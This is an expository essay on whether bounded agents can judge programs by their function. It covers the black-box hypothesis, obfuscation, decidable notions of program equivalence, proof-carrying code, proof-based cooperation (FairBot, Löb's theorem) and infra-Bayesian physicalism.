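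A randomised procedure may toss coins and must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit. We saw that for clocked programs, queries and a limit on length are enough if time doesn't matter. Under the hypothesis, they are also enough for circuits when time does matter. An agent would then be able to judge programs quickly by their function only when a modest number of test runs would have led it to the same judgement.

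The hypothesis implies that P ≠ NP, so proving it would settle a central problem of computer science. If P = NP, we could tell quickly from a circuit's description whether it ever outputs 1. We still could not tell with few queries, so the hypothesis would be false.

### Obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program into a form that is hard to understand but computes the same function. Barak and colleagues asked for a strong form, in which anything one can efficiently work out from the rewritten program one could also work out by querying it. If this were possible for all circuits, the black-box hypothesis would be true. Obfuscating a circuit doesn't change its extensional properties, so a fast test for such a property would still work on the obfuscated circuit. By the definition of this strong form, one could then test the property using queries alone.

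Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. The idea is easiest to see with two programs that share a secret input $\alpha$ and a secret output $\beta$:

- The first program returns $\beta$ when given $\alpha$ and 0 when given anything else.
- The second program takes the text of a program, runs it on $\alpha$ for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

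Anyone who has the text of both programs, even in scrambled form, can feed one to the other and get a 1. Someone who can only query the programs will get only zeros unless they guess the secrets, so they cannot tell the first program from one that always returns 0. The two programs can then be merged into one, and anyone who has its text can run it on that text.

Circuits take inputs of a fixed length, so a circuit cannot read its own description whole. Barak and colleagues solved this by having the circuit process encrypted bits one gate at a time. Given any program that computes the same function as a circuit in the resulting family, one can recover the original circuit in time roughly quadratic in the program's running time. But someone who can only query the circuit cannot predict even one particular bit of its description much better than by guessing. The construction needs one-way functions,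 which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on them.

The construction refutes a broader version of the hypothesis, in which the procedure has to be right only about some chosen class of circuits. Here the class is the circuits that compute the same function as a member of the family. A procedure can find the hidden bit by reading such a circuit's text, but not by querying the circuit.

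The hidden-bit test does not refute the original hypothesis, because a counterexample must classify every circuit correctly. Suppose we extend the test to answer no for circuits outside the family. Given an arbitrary circuit, we can run the recovery method to obtain a candidate for the original, but we must then check that the candidate computes the same function as the given circuit, which is the coNP-complete problem we started with.

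Indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind of obfuscation, requires only that no fast procedure can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) reports that this is achievable under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard.

We could turn merge sort and insertion sort into circuits for lists of a fixed size, pad the smaller circuit to match the larger, and obfuscate both. An agent that values one of these methods could not tell, in limited time, which circuit came from it. The obfuscated circuits may no longer carry out either method, but then the agent has to say what method they do carry out and whether it values that one.

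### Partial results on the hypothesis

Proving the hypothesis would be hard because it would also prove P ≠ NP, and Impagliazzo and colleagues gave evidence that refuting it is hard too. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if there is a reasonably fast way to tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1, and they proved this for certain kinds of counterexample.

Their argument uses the sensitivity of a property at a function, which is the number of inputs at which changing that one output would change whether the function has the property. "Computes $f$" has the greatest possible sensitivity at $f$, because any change destroys it. Suppose a fast test decides some property from circuits, and the property is very sensitive at a function with a small circuit $F$. To find out whether another circuit $C$ ever outputs 1:

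1. Use a known randomised method to convert $C$ into a short list of circuits. If $C$ never outputs 1, neither do they. If it does, then with probability at least 1/2 one of them outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. Shift the inputs of these circuits by a random amount, so that this one input could be anywhere.
3. Combine each of them with $F$, so that $F$'s output flips wherever the other circuit outputs 1.
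4. Run the fast test on $F$ and on each combined circuit.

If $C$ never outputs 1, the combined circuits all compute the same function as $F$, and the verdict cannot change. If $C$ does output 1, one of them may differ from $F$ on a single random input, and the verdict changes if the property is sensitive at that input.

When the property is sensitive at a large share of inputs, a few repetitions raise the chance of success enough. Every non-trivial counting property is sensitive at half or more of the inputs for some function with a small circuit. For a property that is sensitive at only exponentially many inputs, a tiny share of the total, Impagliazzo and colleagues raised the chance of success with a more elaborate technique. The resulting method requires that a suitable $F$ exist for each input length, but not that anyone know how to find it.

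The remaining difficulty is to show that every counterexample has a sensitive function with a small circuit. Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which was open when Impagliazzo and colleagues wrote, implies that any property needing exponentially many queries is very sensitive at some function, but not that this function has a small circuit.

For some weaker kinds of program, we know whether the corresponding hypothesis is true, and the answer varies. It is false for read-once branching programs, which are flow charts that test each input bit at most once on any path. We can tell whether such a program ever outputs 1 by checking for a path from the start to an output of 1, but with queries alone this takes exponential time. The hypothesis is true for monotone read-once formulas, which use only "and" and "or" and mention each variable at most once, because a number of queries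 proportional to $n^2$ is enough to reconstruct the whole formula.

Chapman and Williams instead weakened the procedure that analyzes the circuits. Their analyzers are themselves circuits, of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose gates may have any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose an analyzer of this kind could decide a non-trivial extensional property that some circuit $C$ has and the circuit that always outputs 0 lacks. For any string $y$, we can write a circuit that outputs 1 on $x$ exactly if $C$ does and $y$ has odd parity. This circuit has the property exactly if $y$ has odd parity. Its description is fixed except for the bits of $y$, which we can copy in. The analyzer would therefore compute parity, which is impossible. So these analyzers cannot decide any non-trivial extensional property,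 including those that can be decided with one query.

They also found versions of the hypothesis that are equivalent to a familiar conjecture. For polynomial-size analysts and circuits that may guess extra bits, the hypothesis is true if and only if no polynomial-size circuits solve NP-complete problems. The original hypothesis was still a major open problem when they wrote.

### What a bounded agent faces

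An agent that handles only clocked programs and inputs of fixed length $n$ can decide every extensional criterion, but doing so may take too much computation. If the agent can only run the programs, it provably has to try essentially all $2^n$ inputs in the worst case. If it can also read their code, the claim that it cannot always do much better depends on assuming P ≠ NP or the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The black-box hypothesis, which is less secure than either assumption, is that the same limit applies to every extensional property that takes many queries to decide.

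Proving a program wrong can also be easier than proving it right. One list that a circuit fails to sort proves that it does not sort, but a circuit that sorts every list may have no short proof that it does. If every pair of equivalent circuits had a short, quickly checkable proof of equivalence, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. If they are right, an agent that runs only programs with such a proof will have to reject some programs that compute exactly the function it needs.

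These results concern how the computation required grows in the worst case. A particular program can be much easier to judge, as D is for lists short enough to store. Random tests can also catch a program that is wrong on many inputs, but not one that is wrong only on a single secret key.

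## Which notions of "same program" can be checked?

An agent that cannot recognise every sorting program could instead keep one that it trusts, such as merge sort A, and accept any program that it can check to be the same as A. Its notion of sameness should be looser than identical text, so that C counts as the same as A, but it should never treat programs that compute different functions as the same. Compilers and proof checkers routinely use such notions. But any such notion that a procedure can check splits the sorting programs into infinitely many groups.

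### Infinitely many classes

Call an equivalence relation between programs sound if it never puts programs for different functions in the same class.

> **Theorem.** If a sound equivalence is decidable, or even just semi-decidable, it divides the programs for each computable function into infinitely many classes.

To prove it, suppose the programs for some function $f$ fell into finitely many classes, and pick one program from each, $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Then a program $r$ computes $f$ if and only if it is equivalent to one of them. If we could decide the equivalence, we could decide whether $r$ computes $f$ by comparing it with each $p_i$, which Rice's theorem rules out. If we could only confirm equivalence when it holds, we could run the $n$ searches in parallel and confirm exactly the programs that compute $f$. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that no function has such a procedure. The argument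 needs only that the list $p_1, \dots, p_n$ exists, so we don't have to know which programs are on it.

The theorem applies to every finite set of rewriting rules in which each rule is a procedure that turns any program into one for the same function. Two programs count as the same if some chain of rules, applied forwards or backwards, leads from one to the other. A search through all chains eventually finds one for every such pair, so the relation is semi-decidable. By the theorem, infinitely many sorting programs cannot be reached from A.

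Whether two programs compute the same function is also undecidable for clocked programs. Testing inputs one by one will eventually find any difference between two clocked programs. But no search can confirm every clocked program that sorts, because running it alongside the tests would decide which clocked programs sort, and no procedure can do that.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no test of whether they are the same. He measures each chain of function-preserving rules from one program to another by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the smallest such length over all chains. Renaming variables takes only a short rule, so programs that differ only in their variable names are close together. The distances between programs for any one function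 have no upper limit, because only finitely many rules have descriptions below a given length, and those rules cannot reach every program for the function.

Suppose each program in a language contains two pieces of code and a switch that selects which one runs. We could try to turn any program A into any other program B through tiny edits by typing B into the inactive half one character at a time and then flipping the switch. The typing preserves the function, but flipping the switch is not an admissible rule, because in other programs the two halves compute different functions. A rule that flipped the switch only when the halves agree would need some built-in record of which programs agree.

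The distance is no easier to apply than the function itself. Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate it to within a constant factor, even given the answer to every halting question. The distance is also a poor measure of how alike two methods are. The rule "replace A with B and leave every other program alone" preserves every program's function, and its description is about as long as A and B together. Two short programs for the same function are therefore always close. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, A and D are close for the same reason, but nobody yet knows whether they are.

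### Renaming and normal forms

The finest useful equivalence counts two programs as the same if they differ only in their variable names. We can check this by standardising the names and comparing the texts, which takes time roughly proportional to the programs' length. A and C still count as different, because C has an idle line.

Some typed languages allow a coarser comparison. Every expression in such a language has a type, such as "number" or "function from lists to lists", and the rules for combining expressions exclude endless loops. Examples include Alonzo Church's simply typed lambda calculus and Kurt Gödel's System T, which adds whole numbers and loops with a preset number of rounds. We run a program by repeatedly replacing a function applied to an argument with the function's body, in which the argument has been filled in. We end with the same expression, called the program's normal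 form, whatever order we do this in. Two programs count as the same if their normal forms are identical apart from the names of bound variables.

Suppose we define addition by two rules: $x + 0 = x$, and $x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1$. The program that returns $x + 0$ reduces to the program that returns $x$. The program that returns $0 + x$ doesn't reduce, because the rule that applies depends on whether $x$ is zero, and $x$ is unknown. Both programs return their input unchanged, but showing this for $0 + x$ takes induction, which reduction does not include.

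The same happens with the sorting programs if we write them in System T with lists added. C's idle line sets a variable that nothing else uses, so reduction removes it and C has the same normal form as A. A and B get stuck at different points because they would do different things next with the unknown list. D's check depends on the unknown length of the list, so it stays in the normal form even if Goldbach's conjecture is true. We can't write E in such a language because its search has no preset limit.

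Comparing programs by their normal forms can take an extremely long time. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds the time this takes in the simply typed lambda calculus.

There is also some freedom in what to count as a reduction. Kavvos's theory allows two programs to be extensionally equal but intensionally different. He argues that a program that builds a pair and then takes its first component should count as intensionally equal to the program for that component, since selecting a component involves no significant work. His basic definition of intensional equality does not guarantee this, so he adds it as a condition.

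### Machines with limited memory

The theorem about infinitely many classes assumes a general-purpose language. In a weak enough language, a decidable equivalence can put all programs that compute the same function in a single class.

For finite automata, one can do this by computing a smallest equivalent automaton. For example, an automaton that accepts a list of zeros and ones if it is in ascending order might have four states: nothing read yet, only zeros so far, a one has appeared, and a zero has come after a one. The minimisation procedure first separates the accepting states from the rejecting ones, which isolates the last state. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. Reading a zero leads from "a one has appeared" to the rejecting state, but from the other two accepting states to "only zeros so far", so the procedure separates "a one has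 appeared" from those two. Nothing distinguishes "nothing read yet" from "only zeros so far", so the procedure merges them. Any two automata that accept the same lists have the same smallest automaton, apart from the names of the states. John Hopcroft's 1971 method takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ states and a fixed set of symbols.

A deterministic pushdown automaton also has a stack, a memory where it can read and remove only the most recent item, and it never has a choice of moves. It can check whether brackets balance, which a finite automaton cannot. In 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that one can decide whether two such machines accept the same inputs, a question open since the 1960s. His proof combines two searches. One tries inputs until it finds a difference, and the other looks for a derivation of the equivalence in a formal system. The difficult part was to show that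 every true equivalence has such a derivation. Colin Stirling later gave an explicit bound on the running time, but the bound is far too large to be practical. If the machines may have a choice of moves, the question is undecidable.

These methods compare only which inputs a machine accepts, whereas bisimulation also compares the choices available at each step. Suppose one vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another randomly selects which of the two to offer when the coin drops. Both allow the same sequences of events, but a customer who wants tea may find that the second machine offers only coffee. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair up their states, starting with the initial ones, so that each state can match every move of its partner and the resulting states are again paired. The vending machines are not bisimilar because, after the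 coin, the first is in a state that offers both drinks, and the second has no such state.

The splitting procedure for finite automata also decides bisimulation for finite-state systems quickly. When a system may have several moves for the same event, every known method for comparing only the possible sequences of events can take exponential time. Bisimulation is therefore easier to check for these systems, even though it is the finer notion of sameness.

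On lists of four numbers of limited size, each of A to D is a finite-state system. Suppose that bisimulation counts only comparisons between entries as events and ignores all other steps. Then C matches A. D also matches A, because its only check on such a list is that 4 = 2 + 2. B does not match A, because merge sort first compares entries within each half, while insertion sort's second comparison involves the third entry and one of the first two. But no fixed number of states is enough to sort lists of unlimited length, so an agent cannot use minimisation or finite-state bisimulation to check whether two programs sort every list.

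### Provable equivalence

Sénizergues's formal system proves every true equivalence between the machines it covers. No formal system does this for a general-purpose language, but an agent could count two programs as the same whenever a particular system proves them equivalent. One such system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, which includes induction and so can prove that $0 + x$ and $x$ are always equal. Two programs $p$ and $q$ are provably equivalent if PA proves that on every input they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. This is an equivalence relation, because we can join a proof about $p$ and $q$ to one about $q$ and $r$. If PA proves only true statements, the relation is also sound.

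A search through all proofs eventually finds every provable equivalence, so the relation is semi-decidable and the theorem about infinitely many classes applies. The relation is not decidable, because a procedure that decided it would solve the halting problem. If $M$ halts on $x$, PA can prove the program "run $M$ on $x$, then sort" equivalent to A by writing out the run of $M$. If $M$ does not halt on $x$, the two programs are not equivalent, so PA has no such proof.

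The table shows whether each notion puts the other sorting programs in the same class as A.

| | Can a procedure check it? | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text up to renaming | yes, quickly | no | no | no | no |
| Same normal form | yes, sometimes at enormous cost | no | yes | no | cannot be written |
| Provably equivalent in PA | it can confirm a yes | yes | yes | if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture | if the conjecture is false |

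The entry for E doesn't mention proof because PA can verify any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture by calculation. The conjecture might instead be true and unprovable in PA. D would then sort every list, but the search for a proof would never end.

We can write a program for which this certainly happens. Given a list of length $n$, it looks through all PA proofs of at most $n$ characters for one that shows 0 = 1. If it finds one, it returns the list unsorted, and otherwise it sorts the list as A does. If PA is consistent, this program always sorts. But if PA could prove that the program always sorts, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, easily proves the program equivalent to A. But PA+1 cannot prove the same of the version that searches for PA+1 proofs. Two agents that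 rely on different theories can therefore disagree about which programs are the same, even if neither ever makes a mistake.

### A limit on the length of proofs

An agent can make provable equivalence decidable by considering only proofs of at most, say, 1,000 steps. It must also limit the length of each step, or there would be infinitely many proofs to check. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures proofs in characters for a similar reason, since a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any computer to store.

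The resulting relation is no longer an equivalence. Suppose the shortest proof that $p$ and $q$ are equivalent takes 700 steps, and so does the shortest proof that $q$ and $r$ are. Combining these proofs shows that $p$ and $r$ are equivalent, but takes slightly more than 1,400 steps. If no proof about $p$ and $r$ is much shorter, the agent will find that $p$ is the same as $q$ and $q$ is the same as $r$, but not that $p$ is the same as $r$. A long enough program will not even count as the same as itself, because the statement to be proved contains the program's text and exceeds the limit.

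A limit that grows with the programs would solve the problem with long texts, but not the problem with chains. Suppose a procedure computes the limit from the two texts, and the limit is always large enough for a proof about a single step of a computation. For any $M$ and $x$, let $P_i$ be the program "continue $M$ on $x$ from the state it reaches after $i$ steps, and when it halts, sort the list". $P_i$ and $P_{i+1}$ differ by one step of $M$, so a short proof shows that they are equivalent. If $M$ halts after $s$ steps, the chain $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_s$ ends with a program that only sorts the list, and a short proof shows that $P_s$ is equivalent to A.

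If the relation were transitive, then whenever $M$ halts, some proof within the limit would show that $P_0$ and A compute the same function. If $M$ never halts, they compute different functions, so no such proof exists. We could therefore decide whether $M$ halts by checking every proof within the limit. This is impossible, so the relation is not transitive for any such limit.

The agent doesn't need transitivity if it compares each program directly with one trusted program, A. Its criterion is then "has a proof of equivalence to A within the limit", which is decidable and never accepts a program that doesn't sort. But a second agent that uses B as its trusted program may accept different programs, even though A and B compute the same function and both agents rely on the same theory.

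### Checking a proof that someone else has found

Trying all proofs of 1,000 steps is infeasible in practice. Even with two options at each step, there would be $2^{1000}$ proofs, or about $10^{301}$. Checking one proof takes about as long as reading it carefully. An agent could therefore leave the search to whoever wants it to accept a program, and check the proof they supply.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. The producer of a program attaches a proof that it meets a rule set by the user, such as never reading memory belonging to others. The user's machine checks the proof before running the program. The user does not need to trust the producer or the network, because if someone changes the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the changed program still obeys the rule.

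Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed a similar approach for compilers in 1998, called translation validation. It is difficult to prove that a compiler translates every program correctly. It can be easier to check, after each run, that the output correctly implements the input program. If a check fails, only that translation has to be rejected.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, uses both kinds of proof. They proved in Rocq that, if CompCert translates a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the machine code behaves as the program says. For some steps, such as deciding which values to keep in processor registers, unproved code generates a solution and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported in 2011 finding more than 325 previously unknown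 bugs. In the other compilers, some were in the stages that transform and optimise code. After about six years of processor time, the only errors they had found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

Alive2, which Nuno Lopes, Regehr and colleagues presented in 2021, checks LLVM, a widely used compiler framework that has no such proof. It turns the code before and after an optimisation into a logical formula and gives the formula to an automatic solver. It found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own tests, and the developers had fixed 28 of them by publication. Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a limit, so it misses errors that appear only after more iterations. It also checks only whether the new code can replace the old. The new code must do what the old code does wherever the old code's behaviour is defined, but it may do anything elsewhere, so the old code may not be able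 to replace the new.

An agent that values A can use such tools to accept machine code it could not have understood on its own. It can accept B if someone supplies a checkable version of the textbook proof that B sorts. Nobody can supply such a proof for D or E today.

This helps an agent that wants a computation to happen, because people who offer it a sorting program have a reason to provide the proof. It helps much less if the agent wants to prevent a computation, since someone who wants to run it secretly will not attach a proof of what it is. That agent could instead run only programs that come with evidence that they do not compute the unwanted function $f$. For clocked programs, one input on which the program's output differs from $f$'s value is enough, and it is easy to supply and check. But a program that computes $f$ on all inputs except that one also passes this test.

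### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

Sometimes an agent only needs to know what a program does on one input. In the game from the section on program texts, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against a renamed copy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead of text matching. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

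Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Critch writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked about a version of this case, without giving hints, got the answer wrong at first.

> **Löb's theorem.** If PA proves "if $P$ is provable in PA, then $P$", then PA proves $P$.

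Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" from FairBot's text, because FairBot is defined to cooperate with itself if $P$ is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves $P$, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument also works when the two programs have different texts. Let $X$ be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and $Y$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves that if $X$ is provable then $Y$ is true, and that if $Y$ is provable then $X$ is true. A proof of "$X$ and $Y$" gives a proof of each, so PA proves that if "$X$ and $Y$" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "$X$ and $Y$". The programs can be in different languages and can even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, such as PA+1 and PA with the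 added axiom that PA is inconsistent, because the two theories share enough for the argument to work.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against the program that always cooperates. The second condition needs PA+1 because of how FairBot works. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA has no proof that this program cooperates, and PA cannot prove that it lacks such a proof without proving its own consistency.

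*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show that a pair of programs can make cooperation stable. If one player replaces its FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the first player's payoff is 1 instead of 2.

As described, FairBot would search forever if its opponent's cooperation had no proof. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. The usual form of Löb's theorem does not cover FairBot$_k$, because a provable statement may have no proof within the limit. Critch proved a version for statements $p(k)$ that depend on a number $k$. Suppose PA proves that, for every $k$, if $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$ is true. If $f$ grows fast enough, PA also proves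 $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold. He used this to show that FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself for large enough $k$. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation also cooperate with each other for large enough $k$, provided that the permitted proof length grows fast enough with the length of the other's text.

These programs do not check whether their opponent is the same program, and two programs that compute very different functions can cooperate. They still make errors because they search only for proofs of limited length. Suppose an opponent checks Goldbach's conjecture for all even numbers up to $10^{24}$ and cooperates if it finds no counterexample. Unless someone discovers a proof that avoids checking the numbers one by one, FairBot$_k$ will defect for any practical $k$, even though the opponent may cooperate.

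### Is there a right notion of "same algorithm"?

The checkable notions of "same program" differ on whether A is the same as B or C, so an agent that values merge sort itself has to choose among them. In a panel discussion on the future of logic, Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence that would settle such cases by defining when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. He called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such equivalence exists.

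They first point out that competent people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder, which takes fewer steps, and most mathematicians would call both methods "the Euclidean algorithm". On a Turing machine that represents a number by a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two methods may become the same program. Whether they are the same algorithm thus seems to depend on how much detail the description includes.

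Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on why we are asking. Suppose programs $P$ and $Q$ each run in linear time and use very little memory, and we want to apply $P$ to the output of $Q$. We can store the whole output of $Q$, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or rerun $Q$ whenever $P$ needs another character, which saves memory but can take quadratic time. Someone with a small device would call these different algorithms, while someone with a large one might see only an implementation detail. Blass and colleagues say that even renaming variables can matter, because a program might crash a real compiler if every variable's name were the full text of *War and Peace*.

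Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each by insertion and merging the stacks in pairs. He chooses the size of the stacks for convenience. For 1,000 papers, one can start with 512 stacks of one or two papers, which is practically merge sort, or with 256, 128 and so on, down to a single stack, which is insertion sort. Someone might reasonably regard each of these ten versions as a trivial variant of the one before, even though the first is practically merge sort and the last is insertion sort. The ancient puzzle of the heap has the same form, since removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If the number of papers is not fixed, the chain that starts from merge sort never reaches insertion sort, but there are algorithms in between that do half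 of the work by each method.

Noson Yanofsky had already proposed a definition of the kind that Blass and colleagues reject. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2010), he defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially" the same. For example, two programs are the same if they differ only in the order of two unrelated processes, or in whether the last round of a loop is done separately. He considers only programs for primitive recursive functions and grants that the choice of rules is subjective. In *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), he replies to the criticism by studying all the possible choices together. At one extreme, each program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs for a function are the same algorithm. Each choice in between corresponds to a collection of ways of swapping programs for others that compute the same function. Yanofsky thus accepts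 the main point of Blass and colleagues, that there is no single right equivalence, and works out what structure each choice gives.

Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way computer scientists talk. They say merge sort has a running time proportional to $n \log n$, but not that it has a certain number of states or an exact running time. If merge sort were a particular Turing machine, it would have both. It therefore seems better to identify it with a class of machines, and Dean thinks the most promising way to group machines into classes is by mutual simulation, in which each machine can imitate the other's steps. But he argues that computer science practice does not determine which machines to include or what counts as imitation, so any precise definition would be partly arbitrary.

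Others are more optimistic. Moschovakis (1998), in *On founding the theory of algorithms*, argues that his mathematical definition of an algorithm gives a satisfactory foundation. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes that two functional programs express the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces. If a trace records every step, this condition is again undecidable. Suppose two programs each run $M$ on $x$ for as many steps as their input has symbols, and one of them then takes an extra step if $M$ has halted. Their traces are the same on every input if and only if $M$ never halts on $x$.

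The dispute matters less to an agent than to someone looking for the one correct definition, because the agent has its own values and needs only one notion of sameness, even if other people or purposes call for different ones. The exam-paper example is a greater difficulty, because the chain of barely distinguishable versions arises within a single person's judgement. Suppose an agent gives value 1 to sorting 1,000 papers by merging and 0 to sorting them by insertion. It could change the value abruptly at one of the nine steps between the ten versions, although it can hardly tell the versions on either side apart. Or it could lower the value by 1/9 at each step. The value would then depend on how close a program's method is to merge sort, and the agent would no longer need to say where one algorithm ends and the other begins.

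## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism decide which computations count?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is concerned with whether the physical world depends on a single program's output, whereas the notions of sameness in the previous section all compare two programs. This dependence also determines which programs count as the same. Kosoy (2021) presented the theory, which she developed with Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

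The basic idea, as Kosoy explained it to Filan, is that the universe runs a computation if the physical world would look different had the computation's output been different. If someone types 317 × 529 into a calculator, the display shows 167,693. The display would have shown other digits if the product had been another number, so the calculator runs this computation. A nearby stone would look the same either way, so it does not run the computation. A computation that the universe runs in this sense is called realised.

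### Assignments and hypotheses

The theory starts with a finite set of programs that take no input. An assignment gives each program an output from a finite list. We write $\Gamma$ for the set of all assignments and $\gamma$ for a single one. Two programs $p$ and $q$ that each output one bit have four possible assignments: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with $p$'s output written first. An agent that has not run the programs may not know which assignment is correct.

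There is also a finite set $\Omega$ of possible physical histories. Each history $w$ describes the universe across all of time in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the assignment and the history. If someone runs $p$ and writes its output on a piece of paper, the hypothesis should allow the assignment 00 with a paper that shows 0, and exclude the assignment 10 with a paper that shows 0.

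The theory represents an agent's ignorance of what $p$ outputs with Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without a definite probability. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions over pairs $(\gamma, w)$. If the agent has no idea what $p$ outputs, the set contains distributions in which $p$ certainly outputs 0, others in which it certainly outputs 1, and others with probabilities in between. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected loss over the whole set. For technical reasons, the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and a hypothesis that contains a distribution also contains every distribution with smaller probabilities. The theory needs Knightian uncertainty because, with a single ordinary distribution over outputs, nearly every program would count as running.

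### The bridge transform

Different hypotheses may describe physics in different terms, so the agent's loss cannot depend directly on the physical history. The theory therefore adds a set $\alpha$ of the assignments of outputs to programs that the history does not rule out. A program $p$ is realised if every assignment in $\alpha$ gives it the same output. Any other fact that holds in all of $\alpha$ is called physically manifest. For example, if there are two programs and $\alpha$ contains 00 and 11, neither program is realised, but it is manifest that their outputs are equal.

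The bridge transform turns a hypothesis about pairs $(\gamma, w)$ into one about triples $(\gamma, \alpha, w)$. The new hypothesis contains every distribution $\mu$ over triples that meets two conditions.

1. $\mu$ gives positive probability only to triples in which $\gamma$ belongs to $\alpha$, so the history never excludes the assignment that holds.
2. Take any rule $s$ that replaces assignments with assignments. Change every $\gamma$ to $s(\gamma)$, delete the cases in which $s(\gamma)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The resulting distribution over pairs must belong to $\Theta$.

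In symbols, $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ contains the distributions $\mu$ that meet the first condition and have $\mu_s \in \Theta$ for every $s: \Gamma \to \Gamma$, where

$$\mu_s(\gamma', w) = \sum_{\alpha \ni \gamma'} \;\; \sum_{\gamma \,:\, s(\gamma) = \gamma'} \mu(\gamma, \alpha, w).$$

The second condition means that if a history leaves several assignments open, we can swap one for another and the hypothesis still allows the result. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

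The agent's loss is a function $L(\gamma, \alpha)$, so it can depend on what the programs output and on which facts about the outputs are manifest, but not on how many times a program runs. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as two copies of a program. Two servers running the same program in different rooms might, and perhaps two servers side by side, but it is unclear whether a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors runs two copies or one.

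### Two one-bit programs

The definition limits what a history can leave open.

> **Bound on open assignments.** If $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ gives positive probability to a triple $(\gamma, \alpha, w)$, then $\Theta$ allows the history $w$ together with every assignment in $\alpha$.

To prove this, take any $\gamma'$ in $\alpha$ and let $s$ map every assignment to $\gamma'$. The resulting distribution belongs to $\Theta$ by the second condition, and it assigns positive probability to $(\gamma', w)$.

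Now suppose someone runs $p$ and writes its output on paper, and the hypothesis contains no information about $q$. If the written output is 0, the hypothesis allows only the assignments 00 and 01, so $\alpha$ cannot contain any others. Since $p$ outputs 0 in both, $p$ is realised. But $q$ may not be, because $\alpha$ can contain both 00 and 01. This meets the second condition, since replacing either assignment with the other gives a case that the hypothesis allows.

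Suppose instead that the hypothesis also contains the equality $p = q$. If the paper shows 0, 00 is the only possibility left, so $\alpha$ contains only 00 and $q$ is realised as well, although nobody has run the text of $q$.

A second result of Kosoy and Appel leads to the same conclusion.

> **Dependent programs.** If $q$'s output is a fixed function of $p$'s output in every case the hypothesis allows, we can remove $q$, apply the bridge transform to what remains, and then add $q$'s output back to each assignment.

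If $p = q$, removing $q$ leaves a hypothesis about $p$ alone, in which the paper settles $p$'s output. Adding $q$ back turns the set containing only 0 into the set containing only 00.

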